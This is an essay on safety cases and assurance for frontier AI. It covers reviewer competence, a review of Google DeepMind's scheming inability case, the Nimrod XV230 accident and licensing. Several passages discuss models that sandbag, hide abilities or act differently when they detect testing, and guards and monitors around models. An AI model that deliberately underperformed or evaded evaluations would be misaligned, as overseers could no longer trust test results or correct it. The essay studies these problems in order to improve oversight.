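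The reviews also covered only what Anthropic asked about. A reviewer of the section on automated research had no reason to notice that the February report overlooked the unfiltered contractor platforms. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to look at the whole company because an audit can be right about the best-known product and miss a more dangerous system elsewhere.

Companies still decide whether to get an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August report but had not, according to thezvi, who would "at minimum do so next time". Interest appears to extend beyond Anthropic, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

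### Too few reviewers, often from the same companies

The main difficulty with relying on reviewers is that very few people can do the job. The best way to learn how frontier AI companies train and test their models is to work for one. METR's founder Beth Barnes, like Brundage, came from OpenAI. Such people know where to look, but some have friends at the companies or own shares in them. They may also share the authors' assumptions. If authors and reviewers all learned the subject in the same few places, they may well have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the review will not reveal them.

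A strict ban on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which lead auditors may hold no shares directly in the company they audit, while other team members must disclose any they hold. Someone who recently left the company could answer specific technical questions as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. The danger is that the lead auditor leads in name only and the subcontractor does all the work. ONR's rule about retired employees on nuclear safety committees is a similar compromise.

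Companies could also stop expecting every reviewer to be an expert on frontier models. A competent statistician could have found the miscounted answer and objected to the size of the survey. Judging whether a model has recognised a test takes a specialist. An experienced safety assessor from the railways or the nuclear industry could lead a team that included both, since the ISA Working Group's framework calls for competence from the team as a whole. The leader would have to learn enough about machine learning to notice when the specialist's answer was evasive, which is far less than building a model requires.

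More people could train for the specialist work. Brundage and his co-authors suggest an accreditation programme with a foundation tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus further endorsements in subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. They would recruit academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, because a small auditor might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear of a lawsuit it could not afford.

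Accreditation would not guarantee careful work. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed in that role. Brundage and his co-authors therefore want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body would set standards, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors and perhaps have a second team repeat an audit to see whether it reached the same conclusion. It would need to pay well, because it would compete with the auditors and the AI companies for people who understand frontier models.

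## Is there a body of safety knowledge that AI authors lack?

Showing that an author is competent, or accrediting a reviewer, requires first saying what a competent person knows. Many safety engineers think that much of this knowledge already exists, and that the people who write safety arguments for frontier AI haven't learned it.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue in detail that AI authors lack a body of safety knowledge. They list 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI. Most are papers by AI safety researchers, and two are the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The founding papers justify using safety cases partly by pointing to the industries that already rely on them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI authors adopt the name without the methods.

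### Four mistakes and what they could cost

In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template to help developers argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and the template supports this claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that the model failed forty hacking exercises, a developer who uses the template is assuming that a model that fails them can't invent a new kind of attack. Because the developer never wrote this assumption down, a reviewer may not think to question it. If a customer later gives the model better tools, nobody can look up the assumption and check whether it still holds.

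Another influential 2024 paper, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, suggests turning safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist because fixed rules don't make companies think about their own hazards. A rule that a model must fail those forty exercises might be sensible this year, but next year a developer could still comply with it even if the exercises had become a poor guide to what attackers do. The objection is to replacing an argument with a rule, and it doesn't extend to all standards. Safety engineers use plenty of standards themselves, and Feakins and colleagues later call for industry standards on particular AI hazards.

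Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* has since repeated the recommendation. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and safety authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected them. A regulator who assumed that risk cases were established practice might adopt them without asking why the ministry had rejected them.

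This looks to me like the least serious of the four mistakes, because safety engineers recommend something very similar under another name.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a 2025 paper by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, recommends "counter-cases", which argue the opposite of the developer's claim. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, so arguing the other side is hardly foreign to the field.

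The most serious criticism is that AI authors focus on release and neglect development. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers test for bird strikes but consider safe mainly because of the decisions they made during design. In many AI safety cases, the argument for release is instead that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

Leaving safety until after training could limit a developer's options. A developer that considers biological weapons before training can remove dangerous material from the training data. If it waits until the model is finished, it has to train the model to refuse, add filters and hope that nobody gets round them. By then it has also paid for training, so the safety case's author is under pressure to conclude that the filters are good enough.

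### What these mistakes say about the authors

Feakins and colleagues judged documents, not the competence of the people who wrote them. A researcher may know that a claim needs an argument and still leave the argument out of a short template. Many of the papers are openly sketches, written to explore what a safety case for AI might look like, and nobody used them to justify releasing a model.

There also seems to be no experiment comparing safety cases written by AI researchers with those written by safety engineers. A comparison is needed because established industries make serious mistakes too, as Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, which came from aerospace. To find out whether AI researchers do worse, someone would have to give both groups the same system and have judges mark the results without knowing who wrote which.

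Feakins and colleagues also concede that AI researchers evaluate models with "significant rigour". They think these tests could form an important part of a proper safety case, and that companies are well placed to keep hazard logs, the running records that safety engineers use to track each danger, because they already publish evaluations and system cards. So their criticism is that AI authors test well but don't fit the tests into a wider account of how harm could happen and what the company has done about it.

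### Six reviewers and one real safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is a better test because it concerns a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the case for about a day a week over three months. Each reviewer first read it alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic step by step, made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

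They had much less access than METR had to Anthropic's reports. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they worked from published documents. When they report that something is missing, Google DeepMind may have it but not have published it. They couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

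Several of their concerns are ones that a safety engineer in any industry would raise:

- The case doesn't define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses of more than $1 billion.
- It covers "internal deployment" without explaining whether that means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.
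- It doesn't make clear whether the "model" includes the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- It gives no adequate account of when it will expire, although the company is presumably trying to improve some of the very abilities that the model is supposed to lack.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. Two software failures caused severe harm without anyone at the companies needing to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

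These examples are good but imperfect. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, and Google DeepMind could reply that an AI disguising sabotage as an accident would be using stealth. Even so, an author who had studied how large companies damage themselves would probably have addressed such cases before relying on the premise.

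Other concerns required knowledge of AI. The reviewers asked whether the model might have done badly on purpose (sandbagging) and whether the tests resembled real work closely enough. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was less stealthy than the best humans on the set tasks, but only weak support to the claim that this would hold in actual use.

In their review, Barrett and colleagues praise the case as unusually explicit and say that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field. They add that safety-critical industries require proof of competence for safety roles, while AI safety evaluation has no comparable framework. Google DeepMind had described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", and the reviewers would expect a competent organisation to deal with such a weakness before using the results as safety evidence.

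Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. Yet a week after reading up on the method, the group had noticed many of the problems that they later analysed in detail. Those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance noticed more. This suggests that a capable AI researcher could learn a useful amount of safety engineering fairly quickly, though not that anyone could, since all six reviewers had strong technical backgrounds.

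### What critical-systems engineering offers

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the knowledge that they think AI developers should borrow. They describe eight steps for building a critical system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.
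3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, and repeat the earlier steps if they don't.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Write the overall safety case.

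Engineers are extremely good at the seventh step. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification. They trace the accidents to the fifth step, where engineers check the requirements, and often to the steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong because the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

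AI evaluations mostly belong to the seventh step. If frontier AI follows the same pattern as aviation, even excellent tests will miss accidents caused by dangers nobody listed.

Safety engineers also start by asking how rarely a system must fail, and then work out whether the evidence could show it. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves less than about once in a thousand times. For systems that can cause severe harm, engineers typically aim for about one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is no longer true if the model distinguishes the two.

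Engineers can't rely on testing alone, so they add other protection. One method is a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked device that monitors a complicated system and stops it when it leaves safe limits. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can work from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow without modelling everything in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such methods in the company and national AI frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adversarial testing and on adjusting the model itself, which they criticised as trusting the source of the danger to protect against it.

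That criticism is out of date, because frontier companies now run separate filters and monitors around their models. But a safety engineer would still ask where each guard is switched on and who checks it. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were missing from its contractor platforms for almost a year, and asking for a list of the platforms requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Bloomfield also took part in the Google DeepMind review, and he and Stephen Barrett, who led the review, both worked on the Personal Understanding Statement. The review used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed, and counted departures from that method's style of argument as faults. These works are therefore closer to one school's opinion than to three separate findings. Safety engineers also disagree on some points. Feakins and colleagues say the idea of a "national security safety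 case" would surprise safety engineers, because safety and security have historically been separate fields, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite British government guidance on combining the two, with the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe".

### "The hard problems are about models"

An AI researcher could accept nearly all of this and still think that safety engineers have little to offer on the most important questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or will behave the same way when it knows that nobody is testing it. Railway engineers, for example, have never had to deal with a signal that can detect an inspection and behave differently during it.

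Few people seem to have defended this position so bluntly in print. Clymer comes fairly close, saying that there is very little scientific consensus on how to justify the safety of dramatically superhuman AI, and that developers can't learn by trial and error when one error could be fatal. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also doubts the value of safety cases, but for a different reason. Feakins and colleagues report that he wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, and that he thinks writing safety cases has bad effects on how researchers reason. Safety engineers have had the same worry for years.

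The best support for the position comes from the safety engineers themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby, who say they are not AI researchers, accept that the first five steps are difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. The next two are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. That leaves only the eighth step, writing the safety case, and its author would have little to put in it.

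Feakins and colleagues run into similar trouble. They doubt that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, can cope with large neural networks. They also note that the usual way of rating a risk, by combining its probability with its severity, gives strange results for human extinction, because any probability above zero seems to make the risk infinite. They turn to the British rule that a company must reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable when the stakes are that high.

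The AI researcher is right about sandbagging, but that doesn't excuse mistakes elsewhere in the safety case. An author who can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities can still define "severe harm", find out which teams will use the model and check whether the filters are running. These tasks are easier, and companies have got some of them wrong. The difficulty of reading a model's intentions is a reason to take more care over the protection around it.

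A safety case also has to combine safety engineering and AI knowledge in one argument. A safety engineer who knows nothing about sandbagging might accept 3,000 clean tests at face value. An AI researcher who has never analysed a large accident might put all their effort into the model and overlook the update system that delivers it to millions of computers.

### Software engineers and the exam that nobody took

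Writing an exam in safety engineering is harder than saying that authors should know more of it. Software engineers have already tried to write one.

In the late 1990s the Texas licensing board asked two professional societies for help with a licensing exam for software engineers. One was the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In May 1999 its council declared that licensing was premature and wouldn't solve the problems of software quality, and in June 2000 the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the other society. The ACM worried that the public would read a licence as a promise of reliable software, when knowledge was too immature for anyone to make that promise.

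*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, by the chairs of an ACM task force, explains the objections to licensing. The task force, which included an expert in certifying aircraft software and a vice president of a company that made medical implants, found no generally agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software. An attempt to write one down for software engineering in general had deliberately left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems need.

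The task force also objected to the form of the exam. After legal challenges from candidates, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, each with one demonstrably right answer. Such questions probably can't test whether someone would notice a missing hazard. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, while the technology changed much faster. The pass mark was meant to establish minimal competence, which is a low standard for someone writing pacemaker software.

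Parnas (2002) disagreed. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, he pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories, and argued that the reasons for licensing other professional work applied just as much to software.

Supporters of licensing software engineers eventually got an exam. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (2012) describes how they chose its content. They followed a testing standard that requires examiners to define what an exam covers and justify it by its importance to the job, usually through a study of the work. A task force drafted a survey for this purpose. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board, NSPE itself and two bodies that represent electrical and computer engineers among the exam's developers.

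Few people took the exam, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered in 2013. When NCEES announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam, it had held five sittings for a total of 81 candidates, with only 19 registered for April 2018. The last sitting was in April 2019.

The exam ended because of low demand, so its end doesn't show that the ACM was right about the state of knowledge. Nearly everyone who writes safety-critical software works for a company, and the industrial exemption meant that they didn't need a licence. The low turnout suggests that few people will study for a qualification that neither the law nor their employer requires. Probably too few people passed to show whether those who did wrote safer software.

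An exam for frontier AI authors would fail in the same way unless companies or regulators required it, and it would go out of date even faster.

### Britain starts with a skills framework

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), concerns companies that check other organisations' AI systems. DSIT considered certifying these companies but decided that the market was too young for anyone to write general requirements for their practices, skills and competencies, the law firm Wiggin (2025) reports. Some certificates for AI assurance already exist, but another law firm, Burges Salmon, notes that the UK Accreditation Service, which vouches for certifiers, has not accredited them.

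DSIT chose to build up a profession first. The AI Assurance Consortium began work in June 2026, chaired by BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, which helped write the 2007 guidance on competence for safety-related systems. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies for different roles, and an account of the information assurers need from their clients. BCS expects this work to lead to professional certification later. According to techUK, auditing is the most mature part of the field.

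The order is sensible, since nobody can examine a skill before describing it. But the consortium's first year runs until the middle of 2027, and its framework is for people who check AI systems of all kinds. Someone who audits a recruitment tool for bias needs different knowledge from someone who argues that a frontier model won't sabotage its developer. Burges Salmon's list of scarce skills includes machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards but not safety engineering, although the list may not be complete.

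BCS would like the whole AI industry to professionalise. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that BCS's deputy president thinks this would give the public confidence that AI is safe. BCS registers IT professionals, so it has an interest in professionalisation, much as NSPE does in licensing.

### A competence profile for one claim

Without waiting for a profession to form, a company can take one claim from its next risk report and write down what the author has to be able to do.

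The table is a draft profile for whoever writes the claim that, when the company's engineers use a new model to write code, the model can't get a seriously harmful change past the review process. The profile follows the principle in IEC 61508 that competence depends on the task, and it includes direct tests of ability, which the frameworks for independent assessors don't mention.

| What the author must be able to do | A possible test | Can anyone examine it today? |
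|---|---|---|
| Say exactly what the claim covers: which model, tools, teams and harms | Rewrite a vague claim so that two readers interpret it the same way | Yes |
| Explain why the evidence supports the claim | Find the missing step in a plausible argument that an AI has written | Yes |
| Work out what a set of clean test results can rule out | Solve a written problem using real results | Yes |
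| Know how engineers really review code at the company | Describe the process to an examiner who has watched it | Yes, but only inside the company |
| Say what would make the claim out of date | Sort a list of changes to the model and its tools by whether they invalidate the case | Yes |
| Think of ways the harm could happen | Analyse an unfamiliar software release system that has failed in the past | Partly, because examiners can only mark the dangers they know |
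| Get the best performance out of a model | Find an ability that the examiners have trained a model to hide | Partly, because a model might hide abilities in other ways |
| Judge how well tests predict behaviour in real use | Make predictions and compare them with what happens after release | Not yet, because there are few recorded predictions to mark |
| Tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose | No accepted test | No |

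Some of these tests borrow from the Personal Understanding Statement. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving a decision-maker a plausible but flawed piece of AI output, and asking them to defend the case without help from an AI. Both tests would suit authors at least as well as decision-makers. An examiner could use the second to find out whether an author who relied on Claude to write the argument understands it well enough to defend it alone.

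A candidate could pass every item marked "yes" and still be deceived by a model that hides its abilities, which is a serious weakness in the profile. But those items would cover several of the faults that reviewers found in the Google DeepMind case, such as the undefined harm and the unclear boundaries of the system. METR's complaint about Anthropic's small staff survey falls under the same heading as the statistics problem.

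The profile is probably too much for one person, so a company might assign the claim to a safety engineer and an AI researcher and examine them together. It shouldn't certify either of them as able to detect deliberate underperformance, because nobody can yet do this reliably. The company should state this in the report next to the claim that depends on such detection, where the executive who has to accept the risk will see it.

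## Does naming a responsible person make safety arguments better?

People who want a named signatory expect that someone who may have to answer for a safety case will read it more carefully. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft counts against this. A senior officer led the work, the manufacturer's chief airworthiness engineer helped to prepare it, and an independent adviser signed it off. The safety case still rated the fire hazard that killed 14 people in 2006 as tolerable.

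### How the Nimrod safety case failed

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concerns a single aircraft, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 just after refuelling in mid-air. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air duct. He put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees in a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The crew could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning.

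The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the first duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case was a chance to notice the combined effect of these changes. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that work on it lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

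BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

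The ministry's team signed without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and put H73 in the "Tolerable" category. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The signatures may have made matters worse by reassuring people. A ministry official who saw that an independent adviser was satisfied had less reason to read the reports, and QinetiQ may have assumed that the ministry, as the customer, had read them. If each signatory relies on the others, several people can sign a document that none of them has read carefully.

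Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is a problem for the theory that personal accountability makes people careful, because someone who sincerely believes an aircraft is safe sees little personal risk in signing a statement that it is, however severe the penalty for being wrong.

Reviewers of frontier AI can make a milder version of the same mistake. METR reasonably took some comfort from Claude Opus 4.6's first weeks in public use, but a signatory in a hurry could easily give such a record too much weight.

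### The people whom Haddon-Cave named

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five from the ministry and the armed forces, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists their jobs and what he thought each had done wrong.

| Person | Job at the time | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| George Baber | Leader of the ministry's Nimrod team | Did not take reasonable care in signing off the project |
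| Michael Eagles | Head of air vehicle in Baber's team | Delegated the whole project to someone not competent to manage it |
| Frank Walsh | Safety manager in Baber's team | Assessed hazards carelessly and covered over his mistakes |
| Chris Lowe | BAE's chief airworthiness engineer | Bore the heaviest responsibility for poor planning, management and execution |
| Richard Oldfield | Leader of the work at BAE | Did not admit to large gaps in the analysis |
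| Eric Prince | BAE's flight systems and avionics manager | Was prepared to let the customer be misled about how complete the work was |
| Martyn Mahy | QinetiQ's task manager | Signed off BAE's reports, or approved the sign-off, without reading them |
| Colin Blagrove | QinetiQ's technical assurance manager | Did not stop QinetiQ from signing when it should not have |
| Sam Cowan | Chief of Defence Logistics until August 2002 | Gave too little thought to what a 20% savings target would do to safety |
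| Malcolm Pledger | Cowan's successor until December 2004 | Did not question whether to keep pursuing the target at the same pace |

Only some of these people signed anything in the safety case, as far as the published criticisms show. Baber did, and Haddon-Cave found that he had "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing". Mahy either signed for QinetiQ or approved the signature, and Blagrove was responsible for making sure that QinetiQ signed only when it should. Haddon-Cave criticised the other seven for how they planned, managed, described or paid for the work, so an inquiry that looked only at the signatures would have missed these seven.

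The Nimrod safety case shows how responsibility can end up with the wrong person. Baber's team was responsible for the safety case and Eagles was supposed to manage its production, but Eagles handed the project to Walsh, a civilian who was too inexperienced for it. Haddon-Cave said that Walsh should never have had to manage it with little or no supervision. Even if everyone had known exactly who was in charge of the Nimrod's hazards, that person would still have been unable to do the job.

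An organisation that names the responsible person first may never ask whether that person can do the job. ONR's rules on competence exist to prevent this mistake.

### Very little happened to them

Baber was a group captain when he led the team, and the RAF had promoted him to air commodore by the time the Review came out. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, then told Parliament that Baber and Eagles were in staff posts with no responsibility for safety. RAF police began to investigate both men in December 2009. In March 2011 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that investigators thought they had enough evidence to charge Baber, who could have gone to prison for two years.

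Owen reports in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that Baber never faced a court martial or any disciplinary action. He retired from the RAF and took an executive job with one of the ministry's leading suppliers. The parents of Ben Knight, one of the dead, learned that there was no "realistic prospect" of a conviction, and his mother, Trish, complained that nobody had faced any action.

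The organisations paid more than the individuals did. The Ministry of Defence paid the widows £15 million in compensation after a long legal battle. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*), BAE accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to recover what it had paid BAE for the first two phases, and the government agreed in principle.

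Nimrod is therefore better evidence about the effect of requiring a signature than about the effect of threatening punishment. The signatories had little reason to expect punishment, as later events confirmed. A clinical safety officer who could lose the right to practise medicine might have opened the reports. But a registered engineer who shared the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" might have signed just as quickly.

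We also can't tell much from one case about what would have happened under a different system. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a paper on using similar arguments for data-driven technology, cites Nimrod as the standard example used by people who doubt that safety cases work. It blames part of the failure on the organisation that produced the case, and adds that practice varies so much between industries that it is hard to tell which features of a safety case make anyone safer. The same uncertainty applies to naming a signatory.

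People can also take safety seriously for reasons other than fear of punishment. Stephen Wilcock, a director of engineering in British defence procurement, worked with the families and colleagues of XV230's crew after the accident. In *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, which DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, published for the twentieth anniversary in September 2026, he said this had profoundly affected his own decisions about safety. He mentioned the families but not the threat of a court martial. Contributors to an anniversary tribute are unlikely to express doubts, but his account suggests that the person who signs should meet the people who will fly in the aircraft.

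### People who fear blame may stop talking

Walsh realised at some point that he had overlooked important matters. He did not tell his superiors, and Haddon-Cave considered this his most serious failing. His reasons are unclear, but embarrassment and fear for his job are obvious possibilities. A harsher penalty for the mistake would have given him a stronger reason to hide it.

BAE's managers also hid how much was unfinished, though Haddon-Cave describes a different motive. Lowe hoped that impressive reports, delivered on time, would improve his standing and bring the company new business. A penalty for misleading the customer might have deterred him. The sensible policy for these two cases is to punish people for concealing problems and treat them much more gently when they report their own errors.

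Haddon-Cave recommended something similar. In his 2013 speech he described a "just culture" as a balance between blaming people for everything and blaming them for nothing, so that they answer for what they do but the organisation still learns from it. The balance is difficult in practice because employees have to believe in it before they admit mistakes. If a company promises fair treatment and then dismisses the first person to admit a mistake, others will probably keep quiet about theirs.

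The investigations after the accident show that the threat of punishment can stop people from sharing information. The Review had no statutory powers, so Haddon-Cave could not compel anyone to talk to him. Baber gave him an interview anyway, and said that his superiors had sometimes failed to supervise him. According to Owen, who relies on Trish Knight's book, an investigator told Knight that Baber answered "no comment" to everything when RAF police later questioned him as a suspect. Knight also says that nearly everyone the police approached for a statement refused, and that BAE's staff sent identical letters declining to help.

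The investigator gave her the impression that full and frank testimony might have led to a different outcome. BAE pointed out that its employees were not legally obliged to take part. Anyone under criminal investigation has the right to stay silent, and a good lawyer will often advise it. By then, the engineers who could have explained most about the safety case had good reason not to. If an inquiry is mainly meant to prevent the next accident, it probably needs to interview them before the police do.

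Much of the useful evidence about frontier AI comes from insiders who report their own company's errors, as Anthropic's staff did with the transcripts that its filters failed to exclude. An engineer who expected to be personally liable for the filters might have described the problem more vaguely or taken longer to notice it.

### Longer documents and less thought

Fear of blame may also change how people write safety cases. An author who expects to defend one at an inquiry has a reason to mention every conceivable hazard, so that nobody can say they left one out. But a long list makes it harder for a plant manager to find the few hazards that matter most.

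Haddon-Cave found many military safety cases like this. They were long and repetitive, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He attributed some of the length to consultants who needed to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". So there is good evidence that safety cases become bloated, but only weak evidence that personal liability is the cause, because commercial motives and the wish to comply with regulations explain most of what he described.

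The same complaints had come up after the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, heard that railway companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations. He warned that the documents tended to become bureaucratic, and thought a safety case could often just state which methods the company had used and where to find the details.

### Was it fair to blame individuals?

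Haddon-Cave named individuals but did not think they explained the whole accident. In 2013 he warned that it is easy to blame "the guy with the screwdriver" and important to look for the organisational causes behind him. One chapter of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes what was happening in the organisation above Baber's team.

From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation had about five years to cut its costs by 20%. It reorganised repeatedly while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the aircraft. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, gave up full airworthiness audits, and removed a level of senior officers from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when that level disappeared. One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people who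 wanted to get ahead used to have to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

In 1998 an RAF review team had warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. The notes of a meeting about the report described these worries as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". When Haddon-Cave visited the Nimrod base ten years later, he heard many of the same concerns from the ranks.

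Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures partly explained Baber's and Eagles's failures but did not excuse them. That seems fair, because an officer who had too little time for a safety case amid cuts and reorganisations could still have declined to sign it. Haddon-Cave also criticised the two most senior logistics officers of the period, so he did not blame only the people nearest the aircraft.

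Some critics think he still blamed the wrong people. A campaign website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the decline in airworthiness began with a 1987 supply policy, not the 1998 defence review, and that he ignored evidence of this. According to the site, Baber should have inherited an up-to-date safety case from his predecessors, but they had none, so he did more than they had by commissioning one. The site has a cause to promote, and its argument does not explain why Baber signed a safety case that he had not checked. But it identifies a real weakness of naming the signatory, because the officers who never commissioned a safety case had nothing to sign.

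An AI company could create the same incentive. If the author of a risk report can lose their job over a mistake in it, and nobody is penalized for failing to write one, ambitious people will avoid the task. Accountability for a safety case has to include the manager responsible for making sure it was written.

Responsibility can also become so spread out that nobody feels it. Haddon-Cave found the ministry so complicated that it was hard to say who was accountable for what, and he criticized its large number of safety committees. The best argument for naming someone is that a committee of twelve can leave a hazard open for four years without any member feeling responsible for closing it.

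### Consultants and missing critics

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases instead of buying them from industry, and he drew on evidence that Lord Cullen had heard at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. Mr Brown, the Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, had told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Brown said he knew from personal experience that the process would not work unless a company did it in-house and involved everyone. A report that Cullen commissioned from the consultancy Entec found that employees who helped produce a safety case would feel they owned it and be more committed to its arguments. Several senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

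This is testimony from experienced people, and nobody appears to have compared the accident records of companies that did and did not use consultants. Entec was also describing the ownership that train drivers and maintenance staff feel when they recognise their own work in the document, which is different from the ownership a signature creates. A single named owner can sign a safety case that none of those staff have seen, and hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case.

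The Nimrod also shows that writing a safety case in-house is not enough. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely, but according to the Review the ministry's own team carried out the third phase. In that phase the team finally had to decide how dangerous H73 was, and it got the answer wrong. It did not have the time or the competence to do the work properly.

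Tim Kelly, the York researcher who warned that safety cases often lack people able to challenge them, described six other traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known defect because redesigning the system would cost too much. Another is treating the document as the goal. A third is claiming that the company has dealt with every hazard and referring the reader to a log whose entries are less clear-cut. The Nimrod safety case fell into at least the second and third. Kelly also worried that elaborate diagrams of an argument dazzle people and can make a weak case look rigorous.

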